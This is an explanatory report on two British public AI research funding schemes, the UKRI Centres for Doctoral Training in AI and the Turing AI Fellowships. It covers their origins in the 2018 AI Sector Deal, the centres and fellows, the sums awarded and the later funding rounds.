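# UKRI Centres for Doctoral Training in AI and the Turing AI Fellowships

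## What are the two schemes, and why did the government create them?

The UKRI Centres for Doctoral Training in AI and the Turing AI Fellowships are two British public schemes that pay people to do research in artificial intelligence. The doctoral centres are sixteen university programmes meant to train about 1,000 PhD students in five yearly intakes. The government named them in February 2019 and backed them with £100 million. The fellowships give awards of about five years to researchers who are well past the start of their careers. They also began in 2019, and by that autumn the government had set aside £46 million for them. Both schemes grew out of the AI Sector Deal, an agreement between government and industry that ministers published in April 2018. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that distributes most government research money in the UK, runs the centres and has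 run the fellowships since their second round.

### What each scheme buys

A funded PhD student in Britain normally has a studentship, a grant that covers one person's fees and living costs. Research councils, the subject-based funders within UKRI, give many of these to universities through Doctoral Training Partnerships. In a partnership, the institution chooses the subjects and the range is broad, according to the University of Bristol's *Doctoral training models explained*. A Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) has a narrower theme, often one that the funder has picked. Its students train together in cohorts, the groups that start in the same year. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the part of UKRI that ran the competition for the AI centres, told universities in its *CDT town meeting* slides (2018) to maintain cohorts throughout the training, and directed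 anyone who simply wanted more students to other kinds of grant.

The funder also expects others to pay a share. In its general competition for centres that year, EPSRC (2018) required each centre to support at least 50 students over five cohorts, but would cover studentship costs for the equivalent of only 40. The AI centres had a separate call with its own rules, but they also depended on money from companies and universities.

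A few AI students came in by the older route. In March 2018, the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) told universities that each research council had received a small number of extra AI studentships to start that October, a year before the centres opened. The ESRC would award its seven through a competition led by supervisors across its training partnerships (ESRC 2018), while a single AI centre was to take more than 60 students.

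Similarly, a research fellowship pays for a person, while a project grant pays for a defined piece of work, to which the person leading it usually charges only part of their time. In the first Turing AI round, according to the briefing note for applicants in Newcastle University's *Turing AI Fellowships* (2019), the award contributed up to £110,000 a year to a senior fellow's salary and up to £75,000 to a mid-career fellow's, and could be held half-time. For the later rounds, *Turing AI Fellowships Frequently Asked Questions* (Blackstone, 2019) advised applicants to request resources for all five years but to give detailed costs only for the first two. Fellows could keep a job in a company alongside the award, and applicants did not need a publication record. In return, the host university had to give much more support than it would give an ordinary fellow.

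### The shortage that the review described

The case for this spending goes back to *Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK* (Hall and Pesenti, 2017), an independent review published on 15 October 2017. Wendy Hall was Regius Professor of Computer Science at Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti ran an AI company. By the time of the Sector Deal, Pesenti was vice president of AI at Facebook, which illustrates the job market in which universities had to compete. Hall and Pesenti made recommendations on skills, data, research and the adoption of AI. According to Computer Weekly's *Government and IT industry-funded AI graduate education programme to be rolled out*, they warned that the country could squander a historic lead unless government, industry and universities worked together.

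Both schemes came from the skills part of that review. When the government announced its package of master's places, PhDs and fellowships in 2019, Hall welcomed it as the review's recommendations "coming to life". Times Higher Education, in *UK government names 16 AI doctoral training centres* (2019), also attributed the figure of 200 additional doctoral studentships to the review. But it misdated the review to April 2018, the month of the Sector Deal, and the phrase it quoted about studentships comes from the Sector Deal.

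The UK government's *AI Sector Deal*, which draws on the review, gives the fullest official evidence of a shortage. In 2017, 26 British universities taught AI to undergraduates and 20 ran graduate programmes. PhD enrolments had almost doubled between 2013 and 2015, to just under 400. In a government consultation with AI academics, one institution reported turning down 13 viable candidates for every master's place.

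These figures are weak evidence of a national shortage of researchers. The ratio of 13 to one comes from a single institution and concerns master's courses. It does suggest that able applicants were plentiful and places scarce, and if the same was true of doctorates, paying for more places was the right remedy. As evidence of employers' demand, the government cited a forecast, taken from a press release, that the market for AI technologies would grow by more than 60% a year to 2022. A market forecast is a poor guide to how many people with doctorates companies will want to hire. The government justified the fellowships by arguing that other countries would cause a "brain drain" from the UK, but ministers gave no figures for how many researchers had left or where they had gone.

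### What ministers promised in April 2018

Business Secretary Greg Clark and Digital Secretary Matt Hancock launched the Sector Deal on 26 April 2018. They valued it at up to £0.95 billion. Up to £603 million of this was newly allocated money from government, industry and universities, and up to £342 million came from existing budgets. The £100 million for doctoral training was about a tenth of the package. The government expected industry to add about £60 million to it.

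The government described its promise on PhDs in several ways that do not mean the same thing. In the list of commitments, it promised to "build towards" 200 additional studentships a year by 2020–21, and to have at least 1,000 government-supported PhD places at any one time by 2025. Later in the same document, it mentioned funding 450 new PhD places, without relating that number to the other two. The UK government (2018) advertised 1,000 new government-funded AI PhDs in its press release for the launch.

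If 200 students start each year and a doctorate takes four years, at most four intakes overlap, so no more than 800 students are in training at once. At their planned size, the centres could therefore produce 1,000 PhD students over five intakes, but could not provide 1,000 places at one time. Meeting the 2025 target required larger intakes, more centres, or a count that included AI students on other government grants.

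The government promised a "prestigious global Turing Fellowship programme" for established researchers, with an initial cohort of 10. It was to be open to people already in Britain and to recruits from abroad. Industry was to fund master's courses, with a first target of 200 students a year.

The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* is no longer policy. Its web page now carries a withdrawal notice that refers readers to the industrial strategy of June 2025.

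### Who decides and who pays

Two departments sponsored the deal. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) oversaw UKRI, and through it the research budget, while the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport led on digital policy. Under the deal, the government also set up an AI Council of people from industry and universities, and an Office for AI, which would implement the deal and report to the Council.

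UKRI held a competition for the centres, and EPSRC ran it. EPSRC had already opened its own call in January 2018, for 90 to 120 centres in engineering and the physical sciences with up to £492 million to spend, when UKRI asked it to deliver another 10 to 20 in AI. Bids for the AI centres could come from the field of any of the seven research councils, from the arts to medicine, and needed no engineering content. EPSRC had to change its timetable to fit them in. The slides for its *CDT 2018 Outline Call* (2018) give 31 July as the deadline for full proposals and cite the extra AI investment as the reason for the change.

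For doctoral training, the Sector Deal attached a published figure and a set of targets to a competition that was already under way. Bournemouth University was advertising the competition to its staff in *Funding opportunity UKRI Centres for Doctoral Training in Artificial Intelligence call* (2018) on 8 February, and outline bids closed on 28 March, a month before the deal came out.

The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, ran the first round of the fellowships, after designing the call with the Office for AI and UKRI. EPSRC took over from the second round, on UKRI's behalf, and the institute stayed on as a partner. The Office for AI also kept a role. According to Blackstone, UKRI was to lead the national management of the fellows as a cohort, in partnership with the Office and the institute. In 2023 the government broke up BEIS and gave science and AI to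 a new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which is named alongside the institute in UKRI's *World-leading researchers named as Turing AI fellows*. The money still reaches fellows through EPSRC. The institute's position is less secure than it was, since UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* called in 2026 for significant change in some areas of the institute's work.

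### One package, announced repeatedly

On 21 February 2019 Clark and Hancock's successor, Jeremy Wright, announced what they called a skills and talent package. FE News, in *Next generation of artificial intelligence talent to be trained at UK universities*, printed the announcement in full. It had three parts:

- sixteen doctoral centres, with about 200 students to start each year for five years;
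- up to 200 master's places, which companies would pay for;
- up to five fellowships, in a first wave worth £8.5 million.

The government put its own contribution at up to £110 million, nearly all of it for the centres (£100 million) and the fellowships (£8.5 million). Universities were making up to 200 master's places available, but eleven companies had so far agreed to fund up to 50 of them. There were fewer fellowships than the 10 in the Sector Deal, though the government said more would follow later in the year.

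Eight months later, on 24 October, the UK government, now led by Boris Johnson, announced the same sixteen centres again. *Government backs next generation of scientists to transform healthcare* (2019) announced a £370 million investment in 2,700 new PhD places, with £170 million for bioscience and £200 million for AI. The notes to the release divide the AI funding into £100 million from government, £78 million from industry and £23 million from universities. These are the same sums as in February, and their total of £201 million is rounded down to £200 million.

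| Date | Doctoral centres | Fellowships | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2018 | £100m from government, an estimated £60m from industry | First cohort of 10 | The commitment itself |
| 21 February 2019 | £100m from government, £78m from partners, £23m from universities | Up to 5, with £8.5m | Names of the sixteen centres; partners' pledges; first fellowship call |
| 24 October 2019 | The same three sums, presented as £200m | 5 holders named; £37.5m more | First 200 students; names of fellows; the £37.5m |

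Adding February's £110 million to October's £370 million would count the centres twice and include money for bioscience. The £37.5 million for further fellowships was new and separate from the £370 million, which was all for AI and bioscience PhDs. Government money for the two schemes therefore came to £146 million at the end of 2019, with £100 million for the centres and £46 million for the fellowships.

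Press reports sometimes missed that the government was repeating earlier announcements. *Government announces funding package for research in artificial intelligence and bioscience* (Research Professional News) reported that the department had "unveiled" the sixteen centres. Morgan (2019), in *UK names 14 AI doctoral training centres in £370 million PhD plan*, noted that the funding dated from 2018 but said the host universities had only now been confirmed. Times Higher Education, which published the article, had already listed them all in February. The government later listed the centres among its achievements in *AI Sector Deal One Year On* and, in 2021, in *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal*. When UKRI announced a later set of centres, it dated the original £100 million to 2018.

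### Turing AI Fellows and Turing Fellows

The fellowships' name also causes confusion, because the Alan Turing Institute has long given the title "Turing Fellow" to academics who work with it. That title is an affiliation that brings little or no research money. According to the University of Southampton's *Turing Fellows Research Call 2021* (2021), that year's call offered the title for 12 months on an "unfunded basis" to researchers at the institute's 13 partner universities. The positions were still unfunded in 2023, when the University of Glasgow's *Turing Fellow call 2023* (2023) listed their benefits as visibility, a place to work in London and travel expenses.

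The title of Turing Fellow is also far more common than the funded fellowship. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, reported in *Oxford academics awarded Turing Fellowships* that 400 academics had received the title in one round, 33 of them at Oxford. Queen Mary University of London announced 42 recipients for 2021–22 in *The Alan Turing Institute awards Turing Fellowships to 42 academics*. The UK government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships*, last updated in February 2025, lists 30 people for the whole life of the funded scheme.

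The government is partly to blame for the confusion because it wrote "Turing Fellowship" in the Sector Deal when it meant the new funded awards. Research Professional News also called the first five holders "Turing fellows". The institute helped run the first round, which probably added to the confusion.

King's College London has both kinds of fellow. Elizabeth Black, who directs its doctoral centre in safe and trusted AI, became a Turing Fellow in March 2024, one of 51 appointed by the Alan Turing Institute for two years, as the centre reported in *Dr Elizabeth Black and Dr Yali Du are appointed Turing Fellows* (2024). Yulan He, a professor of informatics at King's, holds a five-year Turing AI Fellowship with funding from UKRI.

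## What are the sixteen doctoral centres, and how do they train people?

The sixteen centres sit at fourteen universities, because University College London (UCL) and the University of Edinburgh lead two each. Grouped by subject, the centres on UKRI's list are:

| Group | Lead university | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | UCL | Foundational AI |
| Language and music | Edinburgh | Natural language processing |
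| Language and music | Sheffield | Speech and language technologies |
| Language and music | Queen Mary University of London | AI and music |
| Health | UCL | AI-enabled healthcare systems |
| Health | Imperial College London | AI for healthcare |
| Health | Edinburgh | Biomedical AI |
| Health | Leeds | Medical diagnosis and care |
| Environment | Exeter | Environmental intelligence |
| Environment | Cambridge | Environmental risks |
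| Safety and responsibility | King's College London | Safe and trusted AI |
| Safety and responsibility | Bath | Accountable, responsible and transparent AI |
| Other applications | Bristol | Interactive AI |
| Other applications | Glasgow | Socially intelligent artificial agents |
| Other applications | Southampton | Nano-electronic devices and systems |
| Other applications | Swansea | AI, machine learning and advanced computing |

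Some centres also have partner universities. King's runs its centre with Imperial, and Swansea works with Aberystwyth, Bangor, Bristol and Cardiff. Swansea's students apply machine learning in areas including particle physics and astronomy, which produce very large datasets.

### What a student costs

UKRI's £100 million comes to roughly £100,000 for each of about 1,000 students, or £25,000 for each year of a four-year doctorate. Adding the partners' £78 million, in cash and in kind, and the universities' £23 million brings the total to about £200,000 per student.

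An average centre would train about 62 students with £6.25 million from UKRI. The centres' own targets were near that average. King's College London expected around 65 students (*King's to share in £100 million investment in AI*, 2019), the University of Bath promised at least 60 (2019), and the University of Bristol aimed for at least 50 (*University awarded an additional Centre for Doctoral Training in Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). Sixteen centres with Bristol's minimum of 50 would have trained only 800 people, so the national figure of 1,000 depended on other centres recruiting well above that.

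The £200,000 is much less certain than the £100,000, because it includes pledges of help in kind, such as staff time or the use of equipment. Bristol's 23 partners, including Facebook, EDF Energy and Ordnance Survey, agreed to contribute around £3 million, while the average for the sixteen centres was nearly £5 million. In January 2023, UKRI (2023) told applicants for a second round that earlier doctoral centres had typically attracted extra support worth 20–40% of UKRI's investment. The AI centres had announced support worth 78% of UKRI's investment from partners alone, and 101% with the universities' share. The difference is unexplained, but UKRI may have been counting only cash, or averaging across centres in every subject.

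Sources also differ on how long the scheme lasts. In 2019 Times Higher Education reported 1,000 students "over five years", whereas UKRI's page gives eight. The five years cover recruitment, and the eight run until the last students finish. Bristol, for example, recruited every year from 2019 to 2023 and expects its last cohort to graduate in July 2027, according to the university's *About the Centre*.

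### Four years at Bath

Bath's centre, ART-AI, is an example of the 1+3 model, in which students spend one mainly taught year and then three years on research. It recruits engineers, social scientists and people with a policy background as well as AI specialists. Its initial partners included Rolls-Royce, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Church of England.

In the first year students take an MRes, a research-oriented master's course. ART-AI divides its teaching into three areas: AI and computer science, engineering and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. Students take specialist courses in their own area and introductory ones in the other two, so an engineer may learn social research methods. Everyone also takes four compulsory units, including an "AI challenge" and a report on their planned thesis. Students must score 60% overall to go on to the research phase.

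Some of the group work includes people from outside the university. ART-AI's *AI Challenge Day 2026* (2026) describes the centre's yearly challenge day, where students and industry experts presented problems, discussed them in groups and reported back to everyone.

From the second year, students work mainly on their own projects. Centres often give a student two supervisors from different disciplines. When UKRI met the centres in 2022, their representatives thought this worked well if both supervisors took an active part. Some students also spend time with a company or another research group. Eamonn O'Neill, the director of ART-AI, mentions both placements and research visits in the centre's annual report for 2024–25. The programme lasts 48 months, which leaves 36 for the research and the thesis. If a three-month placement counts towards the 48 months, it takes up a twelfth of the research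 and thesis time.

Other centres arrange the training differently. The first year at Edinburgh's biomedical centre has 80 credits of taught modules, 20 for a group project set by a laboratory or company and 80 for an individual project, so more than half of the credits come from project work, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Programme structure*. STAI CDT's *PhD programme* describes no separate taught year at the Safe and Trusted AI centre. Students there begin their doctoral project and take their training alongside it, including a group project and a hackathon with industrial partners. They register at King's or Imperial, depending on where their main supervisor works.

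### What King's meant by safe AI

The King's centre used "safe" in a fairly narrow sense. King's College London's leaflet *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe & Trusted AI* (2019) defines a system as safe when "we can provide some assurance about the correctness of its behaviour", and as trusted if the average user can have confidence in it. In STAI CDT's *Training the next generation of experts*, the centre later changed the confidence required for trust to "well-placed confidence", a useful correction because people can trust a system that does not deserve it.

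The centre sought that assurance through symbolic AI, also called model-based AI, in which researchers write down what a system knows and how it may act in an explicit language, such as a logic. They can then check by proof whether the model ever allows a forbidden action. They can also design a planner, a program that works out a sequence of actions, to produce only correct plans. Because the reasoning steps are explicit, the system can also give people an explanation they can follow. Other students' topics included argumentation, in which a system sets out reasons for and against a decision, and norms, the rules that govern behaviour in an organisation. One student, Wenxi Wu, had a paper on safe and fast motion planning for robots accepted at a robotics conference in 2023.

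A proof of this kind applies to the written model, so it is informative about the real machine only if the model describes the machine and its surroundings well. It is also much harder to obtain for a large neural network, whose behaviour depends on learned numbers instead of written rules. The leaflet gave self-driving vehicles and image recognition as examples of AI that may be unsafe, and both rely heavily on neural networks. So the centre's methods were strongest for systems of a different kind from the ones that had prompted much of the concern.

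### What the centres told UKRI in July 2022

On 14 July 2022, when three cohorts had started, UKRI met representatives of the sixteen centres, partly to get advice on a second competition. The published notes (UKRI, 2022) are the frankest official account of how the scheme worked in practice, but they list points without names or numbers, so readers cannot tell how many centres had each problem.

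The taught year unintentionally kept some students in an "MSc mindset", treating the year as a top-up to their education instead of the start of a doctorate, and going to lectures reinforced this. Some centres responded by cutting taught modules and giving marks for what research groups do anyway, such as discussing new papers in a journal club. Students who were keen to publish also lost interest in the wider training. After the pandemic, many students wanted to work from home or lived far from the centre, which made it harder to form a cohort. Some supervisors had never accepted cohort training, and people at the meeting considered giving them an induction.

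Relations with companies were difficult too. Firms made commitments at the start and did not keep them, and the centres had "no mechanism to pull them back". The £78 million was a total of such pledges, made before the first student arrived. Disputes over who would own the intellectual property a student produced made placements hard to arrange. Many students did not want to interrupt their research for a placement, and those from abroad had visa problems. UKRI's rules on stipends during an internship were so unclear that some students suspended their stipends and others did not.

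Much of this work fell to the centre manager, who needed a lot of skill and knowledge but had little prospect of promotion. Managers often left, and the centres lost their knowledge. The representatives suggested more senior grades, extra staff for industry links and student welfare, and a network where managers could learn from each other.

The remark about inflation came from one participant, who warned that with a fixed amount of money "the number of students must come down" and thought it "false optimism" to hope that universities would make up the difference. The warning was about the next round, and the notes contain no evidence that the existing centres had cut their intakes.

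### What the second call changed

UKRI announced the new competition as a "continuation and refresh" of the first. It offered up to £117 million for 10 to 15 centres, each with five cohorts and normally at least 50 students. The rules in UKRI's call dealt with some of the complaints from July 2022.

UKRI told applicants to cost everything at current prices and promised to add an allowance for inflation once it had chosen the winners. That protected each centre's budget, but the allowance came out of the same £117 million, so rising prices reduced the number of centres UKRI could fund. The participant was right to warn about this. According to UKRI's *£1 billion doctoral training investment announced*, its general round of doctoral centres, which ran in parallel, supported about 5% fewer students than its 2018 equivalent because costs had risen.

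The call set no minimum for partners' contributions, after the centres had asked for realistic expectations. UKRI still "strongly expected" partners to contribute, because the Treasury wanted a significant return on the investment. UKRI also planned to press centres for more partner support over the life of the awards. Professional research managers who had helped develop a bid could now be named on it as co-investigators. This gave them recognition, but universities still decided their pay grades and promotion.

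Students still had to take a formal programme of assessed coursework, but UKRI did not prescribe a taught first year, and the new centres have made different choices. Bristol's has kept a foundation year followed by a three-year project, according to University of Bristol's *Programme details*, and Northumbria also puts most of its training and group projects in the first year. York's doctorate is not an integrated programme of that kind, according to University of York's *SAINTS CDT*. Applicants had to put a value on help in kind and match it to the partner's letter of support, which makes the pledge more precise but does not prevent a company from withdrawing.

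The call also required bids to apply AI to a priority area such as health, farming or defence, or to study how to make AI responsible and trustworthy. UKRI sent proposals on the mathematical foundations of AI to the general round.

### The seventeen new centres

After panel meetings in April 2023, UKRI (2023) invited 32 teams to submit full proposals. It funded twelve of them and announced the result that October, just before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Edinburgh again won two centres. The other ten went to Bristol, Heriot-Watt, Imperial, Lincoln, Manchester, Northumbria, Oxford, Southampton, Surrey and York. UKRI described the centres as based at 16 universities, but that number includes partners. Eleven universities lead them, compared with fourteen for the original sixteen centres.

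Five more AI centres followed in March 2024 as part of the general round of 65. UKRI did not name the five, and its list of winners does not make it clear which they are. The list has five centres under a heading for AI, robotics and digital security, but two of those are about cyber security and cyber-physical risk. Oxford's centre for autonomous machines and Imperial's for statistics and machine learning appear under other headings.

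Michelle Donelan, then Science and Technology Secretary, gave the fullest account of the money in a letter to a House of Lords committee on 17 April 2024. The sums in Donelan (2024), with the first wave for comparison, are:

| Wave | Centres | Government money | Partner money | Government money per centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 competition | 16 | £100m | £78m | £6.25m |
| October 2023 | 12 | £117m | £71m | £9.75m |
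| March 2024 | 5 | £37m | £31m | £7.4m |

In its October 2023 announcement, UKRI put the extra support for the twelve centres at £110 million "from all partners", compared with Donelan's figure of £71 million. Donelan counted businesses, public bodies and charities, so UKRI's figure may also include the universities' share.

Donelan expected the £100 million and the £117 million together to support up to 1,900 students. If 1,000 of these belong to the first sixteen centres, up to 900 belong to the twelve, at about £130,000 of UKRI money per student, 30% more than in the first wave. UKRI may be paying more than that per student, because the partners' £71 million includes funding for over 300 students, and Donelan did not make clear whether they are among the 900.

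The letter forecast at least 230 new students a year with all seventeen centres open, a modest increase on the 200 a year in the Sector Deal.

### Which of the sixteen continued

When choosing the second wave, UKRI assessed existing centres on the same terms as new applicants and did not tell reviewers how those centres had performed. Only four of them have a clear successor among the twelve second-wave centres.

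| Result in 2023 | Original centres |
|---|---|
| Won a successor | Imperial (now digital healthcare), Bristol (practice-oriented AI), Edinburgh biomedical AI (biomedical innovation), Edinburgh language processing (responsible and trustworthy language processing) |
| University won a centre on another subject | Southampton (AI for sustainability) |
| Reached the final stage but lost | King's, Leeds, Swansea, Exeter, Queen Mary, UCL healthcare |
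| No follow-on bid among the final 32 | Bath, Cambridge, Glasgow, Sheffield, UCL Foundational AI |

The last group either did not apply or failed at the outline stage. The call excluded the subject of UCL's Foundational AI centre. The centre does not appear to have a successor in the general round either, based on the 65 winners listed in UKRI's *EPSRC Centres for Doctoral Training exercise 2023*.

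Neither of the centres for safety and responsibility was successful, but York won a centre for the safety of autonomous systems, which plans to train 60 people. Its proposal was based on the fact that AI systems and the ways people use them keep changing after release, so a single safety check will not be enough.

### Newer money for AI doctorates

No third competition for AI centres seems to have opened by autumn 2026. UKRI published its first AI strategy in February 2026, according to the OECD's entry for the *UKRI AI Strategy* (2026). In the strategy, UKRI promises to "expand doctoral and fellowship routes" designed with industry, but gives no student numbers or date for a new round.

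Money for AI doctorates has instead come through other programmes. UKRI now classes centres for doctoral training as "doctoral focal awards", and in August 2026 its *Doctoral focal award investments* included several on AI from individual research councils. Queen Mary, which lost its music centre, leads one on AI for spatial biology, and King's leads one on AI and audiences for the arts. UKRI's 2026 call for a Fundamental AI Research Lab also included a six-year training grant of up to £1.9 million, enough for about 15 students at the second wave's rate. UKRI chose two labs that June, led by UCL and Oxford, so UCL has regained some public money for training in the foundations of AI. The twelve centres funded in 2023 are due to admit their fifth and last cohort in the 2028–29 academic year.

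## Who holds the Turing AI Fellowships, and what do they pay for?

The Turing AI Fellowships pay for people who already lead research and the staff they hire, while the doctoral centres pay for people who are learning to do research. Thirty researchers won fellowships between 2019 and 2024. In November 2026 UKRI added twenty more through two new kinds of fellowship, and most of the new awards are for experts in subjects other than AI.

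### Thirty fellows in five rounds

The Alan Turing Institute appointed the first five fellows in 2019. The UK government lists thirty fellows in all, 25 of them with the title of a later round, so the first five were Tim Dodwell, Yarin Gal, Neil Lawrence, Maria Liakata and Anna Scaife. Lawrence is a senior fellow, the higher of the two grades in the first round.

In November 2020 UKRI awarded fifteen Acceleration Fellowships to mid-career researchers, who were supposed to reach a world-leading position within five years. The ten World-Leading Researcher Fellowships were for people who already had that standing. UKRI awarded five of these in 2021, two in 2023 and three in 2024. It wanted to recruit researchers from abroad or stop them leaving, and in the later rounds it asked applicants already in Britain to explain how the money would keep them there. The government's list dates the 2023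 awards to October, which was the deadline for starting work, but the University of Oxford had announced them on 12 June in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford Professors awarded prestigious UKRI Turing AI World-Leading Fellowships* (2023).

Five of the Acceleration Fellows had changed university by February 2025, when the government last updated its list. The universities below come from the original announcements, except those of the 2019 fellows, which come from the 2025 list.

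| Round | Fellow | University | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, 2019 | Tim Dodwell | Exeter | Virtual testing for manufacturing |
| | Yarin Gal | Oxford | Safe and robust AI |
| | Neil Lawrence | Cambridge | Design of machine learning systems for real use |
| | Maria Liakata | Queen Mary | Tracking change over time through language |
| | Anna Scaife | Manchester | AI for astronomy |
| Acceleration, 2020 | Damien Coyle | Ulster | Brain–computer interfaces |
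| | Jeff Dalton | Glasgow | Conversational assistants |
| | Theo Damoulas | Warwick | Digital twins of cities and the environment |
| | Aldo Faisal | Imperial | Treatment decisions in hospitals |
| | Yulan He | Warwick | Language understanding |
| | José Miguel Hernández Lobato | Cambridge | Design of molecules |
| | Antonio Hurtado | Strathclyde | Computing with light |
| | Per Kristian Lehre | Birmingham | Theory of evolutionary algorithms |
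| | Giovanni Montana | Warwick | Learning by several agents at once |
| | Christopher Nemeth | Lancaster | Algorithms that account for uncertainty |
| | Raul Santos-Rodriguez | Bristol | Human feedback to AI systems |
| | Sebastian Stein | Southampton | Citizen-centred AI |
| | Ivan Tyukin | Leicester | Resilient and certifiable AI |
| | Adrian Weller | Cambridge | Trustworthy machine learning |
| | Christopher Yau | Manchester | Prediction of how cancers develop |
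| World-Leading, 2021 | Zoubin Ghahramani | Cambridge | Robust, data-driven AI |
| | Samuel Kaski | Manchester | AI help with designing experiments |
| | Mirella Lapata | Edinburgh | Reasoning and language |
| | Philip Torr | Oxford | Robust and trustworthy learning |
| | Michael Wooldridge | Oxford | Large simulations of interacting agents |
| World-Leading, 2023 | Michael Bronstein | Oxford | Geometric methods for drug and food design |
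| | Alison Noble | Oxford | Shared human and machine decisions in ultrasound |
| World-Leading, 2024 | Subramanian Ramamoorthy | Edinburgh | Assistive robots that users can teach |
| | Stefanos Zafeiriou | Imperial | Generative models for complex kinds of data |
| | Steve Benford | Nottingham | AI, art and the body |

The larger World-Leading Researcher Fellowships are more concentrated than the smaller Acceleration Fellowships. Oxford has four of the ten World-Leading Researcher Fellows, while the fifteen Acceleration Fellows were at twelve universities.

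### From one career to a whole group

| Round | Fellows | Government money | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, 2019 | 5 | £8.5m | £1.7m |
| Acceleration, 2020 | 15 | £20m | £1.3m |
| World-Leading, 2021 | 5 | £18m | £3.6m |
| World-Leading, 2023 | 2 | £8m | £4m |
| World-Leading, 2024 | 3 | £15m | £5m |
| All rounds | 30 | £69.5m | £2.3m |

An average Acceleration award is about £270,000 a year for five years. It pays for the fellow's own time, the university's overheads and a small team, and is mainly an investment in one person's future. The ten World-Leading awards average £4.1 million, or about £820,000 a year, and account for almost 60% of the money. They are meant to build research groups around established researchers.

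*Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellowships* (2022), UKRI's rules for the third of these rounds, allowed fellows to hire postdoctoral researchers, software engineers and data scientists, and to spend money on equipment, travel and training. People arriving from abroad could ask for relocation costs and up to £100,000 to set up their research. UKRI paid for PhD students only in exceptional cases, and each student needed at least two full-time postdoctoral researchers in the group to help with training. It suggested that fellows could also work with students from the AI doctoral centres.

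UKRI pays 80% of a project's "full economic cost", which includes overheads such as buildings and administration, and the university must pay the rest. This may explain why the University of Nottingham's *World-leading researcher named as Turing fellow* (2024) reports that Benford's award was worth £6 million, although UKRI had advertised awards of £3 million to £5 million for the 2024 round. If £6 million was the full cost, UKRI's share would be £4.8 million, just under the £5 million limit.

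### Why the totals differ

Of the original £46 million, £37.5 million was for the Acceleration awards and the first World-Leading round together. UKRI later announced £20 million for the Acceleration awards and £18 million for the World-Leading round, which is £0.5 million more in total, probably because of rounding. UKRI also took £2.3 million from a mathematical sciences programme because some Acceleration bids were mainly mathematical. It is not clear whether the £20 million includes this money.

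In 2021 Rishi Sunak, then Chancellor, promised another £20 million to double the number of World-Leading fellows from five to ten. UKRI split the money into two rounds, with up to £8 million for the first and £12 million for the second. In an April 2024 letter to the House of Lords committee, published on the UK Parliament website, Michelle Donelan gave the total for the fellowships as £66 million, which is the original £46 million plus Sunak's £20 million.

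Six months later the last round cost £15 million instead of £12 million, bringing the total for announced awards to £69.5 million. UKRI had told applicants to leave inflation out of their costs and promised to add an allowance for it, so inflation may account for some of the extra £3 million. The number of fellows exactly doubled, as promised.

### What fellows have to do

A fellow's main duty is to lead a large research programme that advances AI itself. In the World-Leading rounds, UKRI rejected proposals that only applied existing methods to a new problem. Fellows must also develop the careers of the people they hire and speak for AI research in Britain and abroad.

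Fellows must give the fellowship at least half of their working time on average, or 40% if they also have a job outside academia. In the last year half is the maximum, because UKRI expects fellows to have other projects by then. Fellows are supposed to build up enough other funding to keep their groups going, with help from the host university. The first five World-Leading awards had to start by October 2021 and could last up to five years, so those groups should have reached the stage of needing that funding by now.

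UKRI gave no extensions for slow recruitment, so a fellow who expected to take six months to hire someone could ask for only 54 months of that person's salary.

Partners outside the university also contribute to the fellowships. For the fifteen Acceleration awards, they promised more than £10 million in cash and in kind, about half as much as the government paid. For the first five World-Leading Fellows, industry alone contributed £15.7 million alongside the government's £18 million, according to Research Professional News' *Fellowships aim to have “transformative effect on international AI research”*. UKRI set no minimum contribution, but in the 2023 round it required fellows and universities to report whether partners had kept their promises, and warned that EPSRC would "take appropriate action" if they had not (UKRI's *Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellowships*). The doctoral centres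 had complained in 2022 that they could not make companies keep their commitments. The new rule only partly addressed this problem, because EPSRC's grant is to the university and a company can still withdraw.

### Safety, medicine and art

Six of the thirty project titles contain the words "safe", "robust" or "trustworthy". One of these projects, Weller's *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, aims for fairness (avoiding unjust bias), interpretability (letting people understand how a system reached its result) and robustness (keeping the system working when conditions change). Weller planned to develop theory and practical algorithms for all three and to try them in criminal justice and healthcare, where mistakes are serious and, in UKRI's account, the goals are clear.

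UKRI expected the project to involve trade-offs, so Weller was to work with people who use such systems. A court, for example, might have to choose between the most accurate prediction of reoffending and a slightly less accurate one that a defendant can understand and challenge.

Gal's project uses public challenges in Bayesian deep learning, methods that help a neural network estimate how uncertain its predictions are. Gal, Torr and Weller study systems that learn from data, whereas the King's doctoral centre studies systems that use explicit rules.

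Faisal's project at Imperial applies reinforcement learning to hospital treatment. In reinforcement learning, a program works out a plan of action from the results of earlier actions. A program cannot safely experiment on patients, so this one was to learn from existing hospital data and clinicians' knowledge. It would then suggest a drug or a change of dose and give its reasons, and the doctor would decide. Hospital data cover only the treatments doctors chose to give, so it is hard to tell from them how the same patients would have done on a different treatment.

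Benford is working with artists to make robots that embrace and groom people, or dance or play music with them. Benford is studying whether an AI system can handle ambiguous requests and use its own failures as chances to improvise. The artworks will tour, so the public will see some of the results.

### Recruiting from abroad

In June 2025 the government launched the Turing AI Global Fellowships, with £25 million for up to five researchers based abroad. Each could receive up to £4.5 million over five years. The World-Leading rounds had been open to people already in Britain, but the new scheme excluded them. According to UKRI's *Turing AI Global Fellowships*, applicants must have been based outside the UK for at least 24 months before applying, and must move to the UK before the award starts. Applicants could be of any nationality, so British researchers who had left could use the scheme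 to return. A separate grant, which EPSRC expected to be no more than £40,000, pays for visas and moving costs for the fellow's household.

Only universities and institutes with at least £25 million of live funding for AI research could be hosts, and each could put forward two candidates. UKRI counted only grants that the host led and that went mostly towards new AI methods. UKRI funding had to be won competitively, and funding from elsewhere had to be cash. AI doctoral centres and earlier Turing AI Fellowships counted towards the £25 million. The threshold gave a new arrival a strong group to join, but it also meant that a university's past success with UKRI helped it qualify for more funding. UKRI at first also required that at least 2% of a host's academic staff be supported under a particular visa scheme, but it dropped this condition in November 2025.

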